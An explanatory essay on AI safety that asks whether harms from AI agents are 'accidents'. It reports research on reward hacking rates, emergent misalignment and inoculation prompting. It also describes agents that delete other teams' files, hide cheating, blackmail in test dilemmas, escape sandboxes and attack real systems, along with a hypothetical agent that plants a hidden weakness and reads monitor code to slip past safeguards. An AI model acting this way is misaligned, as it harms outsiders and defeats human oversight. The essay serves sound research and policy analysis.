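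Researchers discussed such problems before the systems that now display them existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". Elsewhere it defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior", which need not be unexpected. It lists five research problems and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

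| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Knocks over a vase that is in its way |
| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose | Disables its vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Proper checking is too expensive to do often | Throws out a mobile phone along with the sweet wrappers |
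| Safe exploration | Trying things out does damage | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Uses office methods on a factory floor |

All five now have counterparts in real systems, though some fit better than others. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on tests of current agents, describes a close counterpart to the vase. An agent had to free up space in a cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

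Amodei and colleagues considered penalising a system for every change it makes to its surroundings, but noted that a robot trying to keep a room as it was will also stop other people from changing it. It is better to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. Even then, doing nothing is not always safe, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

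Oversight is difficult partly because simple checks are unreliable. One is to ask the system. CyberScoop reported that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models, the models failed to acknowledge that they were cheating, and fewer than half called it wrong when a user challenged them. Another check is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this may reveal less in future, since Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

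Claude 4 provides an example of distributional shift. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that nearly all of the model's safety training consisted of conversations in which it used no tools. That training had been enough for chatbots, but it did not carry over to agents. Recent cases match safe exploration least closely, because the term originally referred to damage done while a system is learning. The nearest is in Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, which reported in August 2026 that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation.

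### How often current agents cheat

Reward hacking is the easiest of the five to count. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Gray Swan has tested 20 models and keeps its scenarios private so that they do not end up in training data.

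| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The report also describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

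An average over 25 scenarios does not show how the cheating is spread among them. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated once in every 25 runs of each scenario. One or two scenarios may therefore account for the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%, but they could not produce a rate above 50%.

The table is good evidence that a highly capable model need not cheat often. The model with the lowest cheating rate is also one of the most capable in the world, and the rates of two models from the same company differ almost eightfold. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations, but according to CyberScoop the researchers found that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability. They suspect that the tendency comes from training methods.

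Whether *any* cheating is bundled with skill is another matter, because no model in the table has a rate of zero. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of tasks, independently each time, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 tasks is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

Ordinary work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than these scenarios do, but a large company can give its agents 100 tasks before breakfast.

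### Insecure code and harmful advice

To find out which part of training causes a difference in behaviour, researchers have to train models that differ in only one respect, because a ranking of finished products can't show this. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 on programming requests answered with *insecure code*, or code that an attacker could exploit. In these examples, the user had not asked for the flaws and the answers did not mention them.

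The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and here the misalignment emerged from much narrower training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the original experiment and its two control groups.

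| Training set | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Insecure code, with no warning | About 20% |
| Secure | The same ordinary code | Secure code | No broad misalignment |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | The same insecure code | No broad misalignment |

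The unrelated questions were open-ended, such as how to make quick money or what the model would wish for. When the researchers reworded them to resemble a programming task, the rate for the insecure model rose from 20% to 65%. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in one open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

The controls make this a fairly direct test of bundling. Training on secure code did no harm, so fine-tuning on programming is not enough to cause the effect. The educational group learned from the same insecure code without showing the effect, so the code is not enough either. That leaves the relation between request and answer as the remaining explanation. Betley's team suggested that an assistant that slips flaws into code for an unsuspecting user seems to have bad intentions, while one that supplies the same code for teaching does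 not. On this evidence, developers can train a model to write insecure code on request without it also giving harmful advice about money and medicine.

Dubiński and colleagues then tested the educational models with a note about preparing class materials attached to each unrelated question, so that it looked like the training data. GPT-4.1, a later model, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with the note and almost never without it. GPT-4o stayed at 0.3%. The separation had therefore partly failed in GPT-4.1, and the plain questions alone would not have revealed this.

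The same thing happened with two common remedies. The first is to mix good examples in with the bad ones. GPT-4o models trained on such mixtures gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the plain questions, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when the researchers told the models to format their answers as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3% for the mixture with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the mixture with 90%. The second remedy, training on good examples afterwards, worked better. After 10,000 good examples, the rate with the Python instruction was only 0.41%, though that was still several times the rate without it.

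In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Mixing in the harmless recipes had only hidden the unwanted disposition, and a tester who had not seen the recipes would probably not have thought to ask about fishing.

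A network trained on examples of only one kind of misbehaviour can learn to misbehave in general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports an argument by Soligo and colleagues that this broad misalignment is easier to induce than the narrow kind. Dubiński and colleagues add that the two have distinct representations inside the network and that fine-tuning produces the broad one by default. If so, researchers can produce a network with only the narrow misbehaviour, but developers who train in the usual way will get the broad kind.

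Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes it as considerably less robust than earlier work implied. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately. Much of this apparent improvement depended on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the lengths matched, the models could be pushed back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

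Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested 8 open models on 13 training sets that induce the effect. For 12 of the sets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. Fine-tuning itself or leading questions therefore probably don't explain the whole effect, although they trained each model only once on each set. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, so a single percentage, like Gray Swan's average, is a poor guide to what an affected model will do.

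### Cheating that spreads

Betley's experiment tests whether one unwanted behaviour, writing insecure code, brings others with it. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid studied something closer to a skill that developers want. They trained models with *reinforcement learning* in a setting like the one that produces the company's commercial models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Models that learned to cheat on their tasks also became misaligned more broadly.

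The researchers reduced the wider misalignment by telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. Dubiński and colleagues report that this cut the misalignment by 75% to 90%. MacDiarmid's team thinks a model learns from the text it is first trained on to associate cheating with bad character in general. If the instructions permit the cheating, it no longer suggests bad character, much as insecure code was innocent when the teacher asked for it.

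Inoculation stops cheating from leading to the wider misalignment, but the model still learns to cheat as it learns to program, because inoculation permits cheating rather than discouraging it. Developers who want honest repairs still need better tests or a better training signal.

MacDiarmid's team also tried ordinary safety training based on conversations. Misalignment disappeared on tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agents. Claude 4 showed the same pattern, as its safety training covered conversations but not tool use.

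An inoculated model may also behave badly when it is given its training instruction again. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so. When they later repeated the instruction and asked about other subjects, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had been trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's. In a harsher test, they trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Afterwards, most of the models nearly always claimed to be Hitler when given that instruction, and almost never did otherwise. Some also claimed to be Hitler when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character.

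These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the methods differ. Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning, and both features helped in the smaller experiments. Including reasoning in the training data of another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, cut its misaligned answers under the repeated instruction from 18.4% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues also suspect that inoculation works better for cheating than for imitating Hitler, because cheating is less strongly associated with evil. They did not test full reinforcement learning, so it is still unclear how much hidden misalignment inoculation leaves in commercial models.

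### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues tested which kinds of training remove an unwanted behaviour across the widest range of situations. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Before further training, it did such things in 22% of cases. They then fine-tuned it on different sets of examples and measured the size of each set in tokens (words or pieces of words).

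| Further training | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples resemble the test least, because a person has the dilemma and the model only discusses it. Yet they worked as well as a set 28 times as large in which the model itself faced temptation, and the model trained on them also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, the rate was 19%.

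Training on copies of the test was less useful. It lowered the test score but did not reduce misalignment in audits of other situations, so it mainly made the remaining problem harder to see. Anthropic had trained a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this way. The model almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training.

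Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4's safety training had left a gap, which the model filled with what it had read about AI, including science fiction. They had earlier suspected that rewards elsewhere in its training encouraged blackmail. If those rewards had been for useful skills, the blackmail might have come with the skills. The model behaved worse when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning.

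Training separates a failure from a model only if it doesn't ruin the model's other abilities. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) checked for this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery of the user. The best methods substantially reduced all ten while largely preserving general ability, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

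However, all ten failures already had public benchmarks, and developers cannot train against a behaviour nobody has thought to measure. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, judged in December 2026 that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change what it does only in narrow contexts. The success with advice examples is an exception, and its discoverers went through many failed datasets to find it. The evidence therefore favours separation for known failures. With unknown ones, developers are in the same position as Rushby's engineers, who proved every property they had listed and then ran into a problem with one they had not listed.

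### Why a good test score does not make a system safe

All these experiments measure a model. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object that a model is only one component, while safety belongs to the whole system in use, including the people who operate it, the organisation that bought it and the incentives they work under. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common test score that gives the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a scan with a tumour, above a random negative one. The title recalls *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the American car industry.

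An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Two hospitals buy the same model, which detects 90% of tumours. Their doctors detect 80%, and the errors are independent. In one hospital, doctors read every scan and the model checks every scan as well, so a tumour escapes only if both miss it:

0.2 × 0.1 = 2%.

In the other, doctors save time by reading only the scans that the model flags. A tumour then has to get past both, and the share missed is

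1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%.

Out of 1,000 tumours, one hospital misses 20 and the other 280, with the same model and the same score.

Kroll and colleagues describe a case from American health care. A model selected patients for extra help, using the cost of their past care as a measure of how ill they were. Because of inequalities in the health system, Black patients' care had cost less than that of other patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but overlooked this. Testing how well the model predicted costs could not have revealed the problem, since the harm came from using a cost estimate to decide who was ill.

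They find the same mistake in older industries. They write that Boeing argued to regulators that the 737 MAX's new control software had already worked well in a military tanker. The MAX and its software both differed from the tanker's in important ways.

The Dutch researcher Roel Dobbe has similarly argued for applying system safety to AI. Kroll and colleagues cite his work for the claim that much AI safety work wrongly equates a better-functioning model with a safer system, and so passes responsibility to front-line developers and consumers. A hazard analysis such as Leveson's STPA would start from the possible losses and work back to the model, rather than start from the model's score.

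The objection is right about what a score can establish, but the score still matters. If the hospitals' model improved from 90% to 95%, missed tumours would fall from 20 to 10 in one hospital and from 280 to 240 in the other. Kroll and colleagues call good component properties necessary. They also reject questions about risk "from AI" as such, but here the case for treating the model as one more component is weaker. Engineers can list the few actions a valve can take, but an agent with access to a company's files can take far more, and which ones it takes depends on its training.

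The loss of the file in the shared cache had causes at both levels. The agent tended to delete files it had not checked, and somebody had given it permission to delete other teams' files. Removing that permission would have prevented the loss however the agent had been trained. But people use agents because they can do many things without asking, so an agent stripped of every permission it might misuse would be of little use.

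### Perrow's theory applied to AI

Perrow held that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A large neural network seems to fit the first condition very well, since its parameters affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. Coupling depends on how people use the network. Someone who reads a chatbot's advice and thinks it over has time to catch a mistake, but there is no such time when an agent changes a shared database and other programs act on the change within seconds. The theory therefore predicts more accidents in the second case even if the model is the same, a difference that nobody could predict from a score for the model.

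His warning about safety devices also applies to AI. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor is an extra part that can make its own mistakes, and it may share the blind spots of the model it watches if both learned from similar data. Ariane 5's backup unit was no help for much the same reason. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures can become correlated across whole institutions that depend on the same models.

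They caution, though, that anyone who applies Perrow's conclusion to a particular use of AI has to say which interactions matter. Responsibility for an AI system is usually divided among developers, managers, operators, regulators and users. This can leave gaps that nobody watches, but it can also provide checks if everyone's role is clear.

Many known incidents can be explained without Perrow's theory. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide something. A single agent's disposition explains much of this behaviour, without any surprising combination of small failures. But METR set out to collect deliberate acts, so the catalogue cannot show how often harm arises from interactions instead.

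Kroll and colleagues draw on Perrow but disagree with him about foresight. They studied disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger and concluded that people usually knew the dangers beforehand and did not act on them. AI has produced both unforeseen and foreseen failures. Betley's team found emergent misalignment by accident, and hardly anyone would have predicted that training a model on faulty code could make it praise Nazis. But the risk that an agent would destroy something in its way was already known, because Amodei and colleagues had described a robot knocking over a vase in its path ten years before the file disappeared.

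Loosening the coupling helps in either case, because nobody has to predict what an agent will do. A company can keep deleted files for a month, make its agents wait for approval before doing anything irreversible, and limit how many systems one agent can reach. Each of these measures gives up some of the speed the company bought the agents for.

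## Whether harm from a goal-seeking AI counts as an accident

A company that reduces its AI agents' permissions is guarding against them much as it would against a valve that might stick. Some people who work on AI risk think this comparison is wrong for a system that pursues a goal, meaning one that chooses actions for their results and tries others when those are blocked. They don't consider harm from such a system an accident.

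### The argument against the word

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An accident is a departure from a system's normal working, as when a brake cable snaps.
2. A system that pursues an aim is working normally when it finds effective ways to reach it.
3. If the aim is harmful, the harm comes from the system working normally.
4. The harm is therefore no accident.

People who argue this way also object that "accident" suggests a single mishap in a system that otherwise works well. They expect a very capable system to do harm by following any specification people now know how to write, so the harm would not be an isolated failure.

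The first premise conflicts with Leveson's definition, which covers losses such as Mars Polar Lander, where every part worked as specified. But the premise is unnecessary if the argument rests on the word "unplanned" in her definition, since a system that works out how to do something harmful has in a sense planned it.

The usual reply is that the AI's aim is itself an unwanted property, because the developers did not choose it. It came from training and differs from the function they were trying to build. On this view, the aim is a disposition of the trained system, and the harmful act is the event that manifests it.

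An example from Dragan's (2024) talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, helps to separate the two positions. A user asks an AI model to book a table at a full restaurant. The model hacks the booking system and replaces somebody else's name with the user's. The user sees the reservation and gives a thumbs up, which teaches the model to do the same again.

We can call a loss accidental relative to a person or system that neither wanted nor planned it. The other diner's loss is not accidental relative to the model, because the restaurant was full and the model could only get a table by taking someone else's. It is accidental relative to the developers, who wanted an assistant that makes honest bookings. The two sides can both be right because they are judging the loss against different intentions.

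In the Trim case, most of the Lords called a planned killing an accident because the victim did not intend it. On that reasoning, harm to a person could be an accident even if the AI system that caused it planned every step.

Some harm is accidental even relative to the system's own goal, because the harm does nothing to help achieve it. The agent that deleted another team's file from a shared cache did so to free space, and its plan would have worked just as well if the file had been worthless.

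### Krueger and his critics

Judging accidents by the developers' intention may seem to excuse the developers. Researchers, including Amodei and colleagues in "Concrete Problems", often divide AI risk into *misuse*, in which people use AI to do harm, and accidents, in which they cause harm without meaning to. In a short post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argued that "accident" makes a painfully obvious danger sound unpredictable and so absolves the people who ignored it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin.) He also objected that "misuse" suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are just somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

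Krueger expects people who should know better to deploy AI recklessly, and neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes that. He thinks this happens by default with any technology that can seriously harm outsiders, unless somebody regulates it. He compares it to climate change, since a coal-fired power station warms the planet without malfunctioning or being misused.

Several replies questioned what Krueger took "accident" to mean. John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, associated the word with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", which is how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Shah thought Krueger's preferred word, "structural", was the one that sounded as if nobody in particular had done wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good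 point, but worried that blaming developers makes people think the answer is for developers to take more care, when their incentives push them to take less.

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, wanted a word to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that does so because they wanted it to. In his experience, newcomers keep assuming that any warning is about the second case, even after hearing many times that it is about the first. Krueger replied, "A known side-effect is not an accident." Byrnes answered that people get blamed for accidents all the time. A driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and crashes through the front door of a shop has had an accident, and the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame.

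Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, defended the distinction between outcomes that developers intend and outcomes they don't. Bensinger thought a term like "recklessness risk" would be worse than "accident", because researchers who don't feel reckless would decide it didn't apply to them, and everyone would argue about the developers' psychology instead of examining the AI's properties. Bensinger's objection to "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

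Krueger's remark about side effects is too strong as a general rule. It fits harm that is nearly certain, but a crash caused by a T-tail aircraft's known tendency to deep-stall is still an accident. A developer who expects a 10% chance of catastrophe and goes ahead falls between these cases. If the catastrophe happens, it seems right to call it both an accident and reckless, as people do when a drunk driver hits a wall, because whether somebody meant the harm is separate from whether they should have run the risk.

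Krueger later added that he objected less to the two words than to treating them as the only options, and Byrnes agreed on this point. Suppose two countries order their AI systems to win a war, and the fighting wipes out humanity. The systems would have done what their owners asked, and neither country need have been malicious.

### Structural risk

One commenter on Krueger's post quoted a 2019 article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who wanted people to consider *structure* as well as misuse and accidents. By structure they meant how a technology changes the setting in which people act. A technology might make attackers harder to distinguish from defenders, or make a competition look winner-take-all. It might also force people to choose between private gain and avoiding public harm, or between a system's performance and its safety.

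A hypothetical example shows how structure can produce harm. Two companies each choose whether to test a product carefully or rush it out. If they make the same choice, each earns 5. If only one rushes, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. Each rushed product also creates a risk of disaster that costs each company 1 on average and costs the public far more.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
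| **A is careful** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 7 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 7, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

A and B each gain 2 by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and each ends up with 3 instead of 5. Neither wants a disaster, and both can see that they are making one more likely. An investigator who later found a fault in A's product could correctly call the disaster an accident and recommend better testing, but A would still have had a reason to skip the tests. A rule that bound both companies would remove that reason.

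Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to complement those of accidents and misuse, so the same event can be an accident and have structural causes. Krueger thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, but notes that a structural risk may still involve an AI that is out of control.

### Where recent classifications put accidents

Two years after that exchange, Google DeepMind published a long safety strategy with Shah as its first author. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which for its purposes means AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe four areas of risk:

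- **Misuse.** A user instructs the AI to do harm, against the developer's wishes.
- **Misalignment.** The AI *knowingly* does harm that the developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes.** A short sequence of outputs does harm, and the AI did not know that it would. An agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks.** The harm arises among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing just one of them would not have prevented it.

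The difference between a mistake and misalignment depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. It covers both a bias that works like an instinct and a model that has learned in training to believe that some harmful act is good. They don't claim that their four areas are exhaustive or free of overlap.

Dragan, also an author of that strategy, had made a similar division in her talk, into misuse, systemic risks, accidents and "optimized misalignment". She used "accident" for cases where people give an AI power over something consequential and it unintentionally causes a bad outcome, and "optimized misalignment" for cases where it pursues the wrong goal effectively.

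Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, divide the causes of risk into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects. They list accidents separately, with competition between developers and corporate indifference, as "risk amplifiers" that make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. They write that misaligned systems "work exactly as programmed", which is close to the argument against calling the harm from such systems an accident. The phrase does not describe a trained network well, because nobody programs its aims.

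Harm can also be analysed without the word "accident". *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) uses the terms "loss" and "hazard", defined much as in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. Neither definition depends on whether a person or system intended the harm.

Some real events from 2026 are harder to classify as accidents or not than the overloaded power line. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the models on the open internet. Stan (2026) writes in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". But one model then uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python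 software, and others attacked real systems.

The other event was a hacking test by the British institute AISI, which had deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

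The entries below follow from the definitions; the people who devised the schemes did not sort these events themselves.

| Scheme | Overloaded power line | Misconfigured simulation | British test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident or misuse | Accident | Accident | Accident |
| Shah and colleagues | Mistake | Mistake or misalignment | Probably misalignment |
| Dragan | Accident | Accident or optimized misalignment | Probably optimized misalignment |
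| Grey and Segerie | Accident, as an amplifier | Misalignment, amplified by an accident | Misalignment |
| Mylius | Loss: a power cut. Hazard: too much current in a weak line | Loss: damage to outsiders' systems. Hazard: a hacking agent is online without anyone's knowledge | Loss: harm to outsiders. Hazard: a hacking agent is online without adequate limits |

A fair criticism of the oldest scheme is that it puts all three events in one category. The misconfigured simulation is hard to classify under the newer schemes, because a model that believed its targets were imaginary did not knowingly harm anyone. Yet Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to two alignment problems as well as a security failure. One is a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The other is *motivated reasoning*, in which a model reaches a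 conclusion because it suits the task, and this does not clearly count as either knowing or unknowing.

How people classify an incident tends to match the remedy they favor. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that AI safety researchers have mostly seen the year's incidents as a crisis for alignment, whereas security specialists blame companies for neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan see the incidents primarily as a security problem. They think extra company spending would now do more good if it went to controlling agents rather than aligning them, though they add that the problem of controlling more capable agents remains unsolved.

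### Faults that happen and systems that search

The distinction between a mistake and misalignment matters most when engineers decide how far to trust a set of safeguards. Suppose there are a million ways for an agent to do some kind of damage. Three safeguards stand in its way, and each misses 1% of the million, independently of the others. If the agent stumbles into one of the million at random, the chance that it gets past all three is

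0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. If the agent is looking for a way through, what matters is whether one exists. On average, one of the million gets past all three safeguards, and the chance that there is at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Engineers can calculate the chance that a fault gets past a set of safeguards by multiplying the probabilities that each one fails, as long as the safeguards fail independently. The same calculation is meaningless for a system that, unlike a fault, looks for gaps in those safeguards and can find them.

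The second figure is a worst case. An agent that tried the million ways one after another would almost certainly set off an alarm on the first attempt. To avoid this, it has to find the gap undetected, for instance by reading the monitor's code. The danger therefore depends on how capable the agent is and how much of its reasoning people can see.

For this reason Shah and colleagues treat mistakes and misalignment differently. When there is no adversary, they expect testing and other ordinary safety engineering to work about as well on an AI's mistakes as on people's. They also propose releasing AI in stages, checking each action, and keeping AI away from decisions with extreme stakes. They try to prevent misalignment by training a model with the right aims, but also assume that they may have failed. They therefore treat the model as computer security treats an untrusted insider, by limiting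 its access and monitoring its work.

Dragan describes how an agent could come to act like such an insider. A company trains a coding agent by giving it positive feedback whenever people accept and deploy one of its changes. The agent learns to produce changes that get deployed, which are slightly different from the changes people want. Later the company gives it more permissions and stops reading every change. The agent's most effective move is then to deploy a change with a hidden weakness that lets it deploy more without approval, because people who want to check its work are now an obstacle to its aim.

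Audiences often ask Dragan how a model could be clever enough to cause such harm but too stupid to see that nobody wants it. She replies that the model would see it. Ten years ago she feared that a cleaning robot might not realise that people value a house of cards, but today's models know such things. However, developers train a model on a learned measure of what people approve of, and they have no reliable way to make it pursue what it knows they want. If it pursues a goal that it knows is unwanted, it does better by hiding what it is doing. A model that misunderstands what people want has no reason to hide anything, so people get many chances to correct it.

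### Soares's rocket

Nate Soares of MIRI made a related distinction at the end of 2015 by imagining a civilisation that builds rockets before it discovers calculus. *Safety engineering* is the work of keeping the rocket from exploding and keeping the crew alive. *Target selection* is choosing where on the Moon to land. *Alignment theory* is working out how to get there, which is harder than pointing the nose at the Moon and correcting the course on the way. Such a civilisation might reach space with enough trial and error, but it would not know how to steer to a particular place.

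MIRI therefore worked on simplified problems. Its equivalent for rockets would be to ask how to fire a cannonball into orbit around a perfectly round Earth without air. For a cannonball fired horizontally at ground level, the answer is

v = √(gR) = √(9.81 × 6,371,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R the Earth's radius. Nobody launches spacecraft this way, but an engineer who can't answer the question isn't ready to plan a trip to the Moon. No improvement in the strength of the cannonball would supply the answer, either.

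One commenter objected that rockets are about a thousand years old, but nobody got one to the Moon until people had calculus. The commenter argued that traveling safely required much the same knowledge as traveling at all, and compared MIRI to tenth-century Chinese philosophers trying to make a Saturn V safe based on what they knew of fire arrows. A defender of MIRI replied that its work was more like Chinese mathematicians studying calculus and gravity, which would be hard but much easier than safety engineering for a rocket nobody had designed.

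Another objection was to Soares's claim that much of the work would be done if people could program a very powerful computer to reliably pursue a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. A commenter replied that ordinary programs already pursue simple goals without endangering anyone. Google Maps looks for the shortest route, but it does not hack construction machinery to build a bridge. This is a fair description of programs that use fixed methods, but it applies much less well to an agent that hacks a restaurant's booking system to get a table.

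Later developments have partly supported Soares. Developers have built very capable systems with hardly any theory of what those systems aim at, much as his civilisation reached space without calculus. But experiments with training have reduced many known failures without idealised theory. MIRI has become more pessimistic. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Soares, expect human extinction if anyone uses anything like current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything. They call for an aggressive government response.

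Soares's distinction doesn't settle whether the harm is an accident. NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter because one program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and another read them as newton-seconds, so the spacecraft came in far too low. This was a failure to steer and the hardware had no fault, but NASA still appointed a "mishap investigation board".

### Learning from accidents

Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and engineers changed the next design. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth thinks this loop of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again works well in most technical fields. He argues that if it also works for AI alignment, humanity probably survives, so people who want to reduce existential risk should concentrate on the cases where it fails.

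The loop works only if people survive the accidents and notice them. Grey and Segerie point out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe. Accidents can also be hard to notice, even when the models are not especially careful to hide, as in the four Anthropic incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three of them. It discovered the fourth, which had happened in January 2026, only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

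Tests before release may not reveal much either. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

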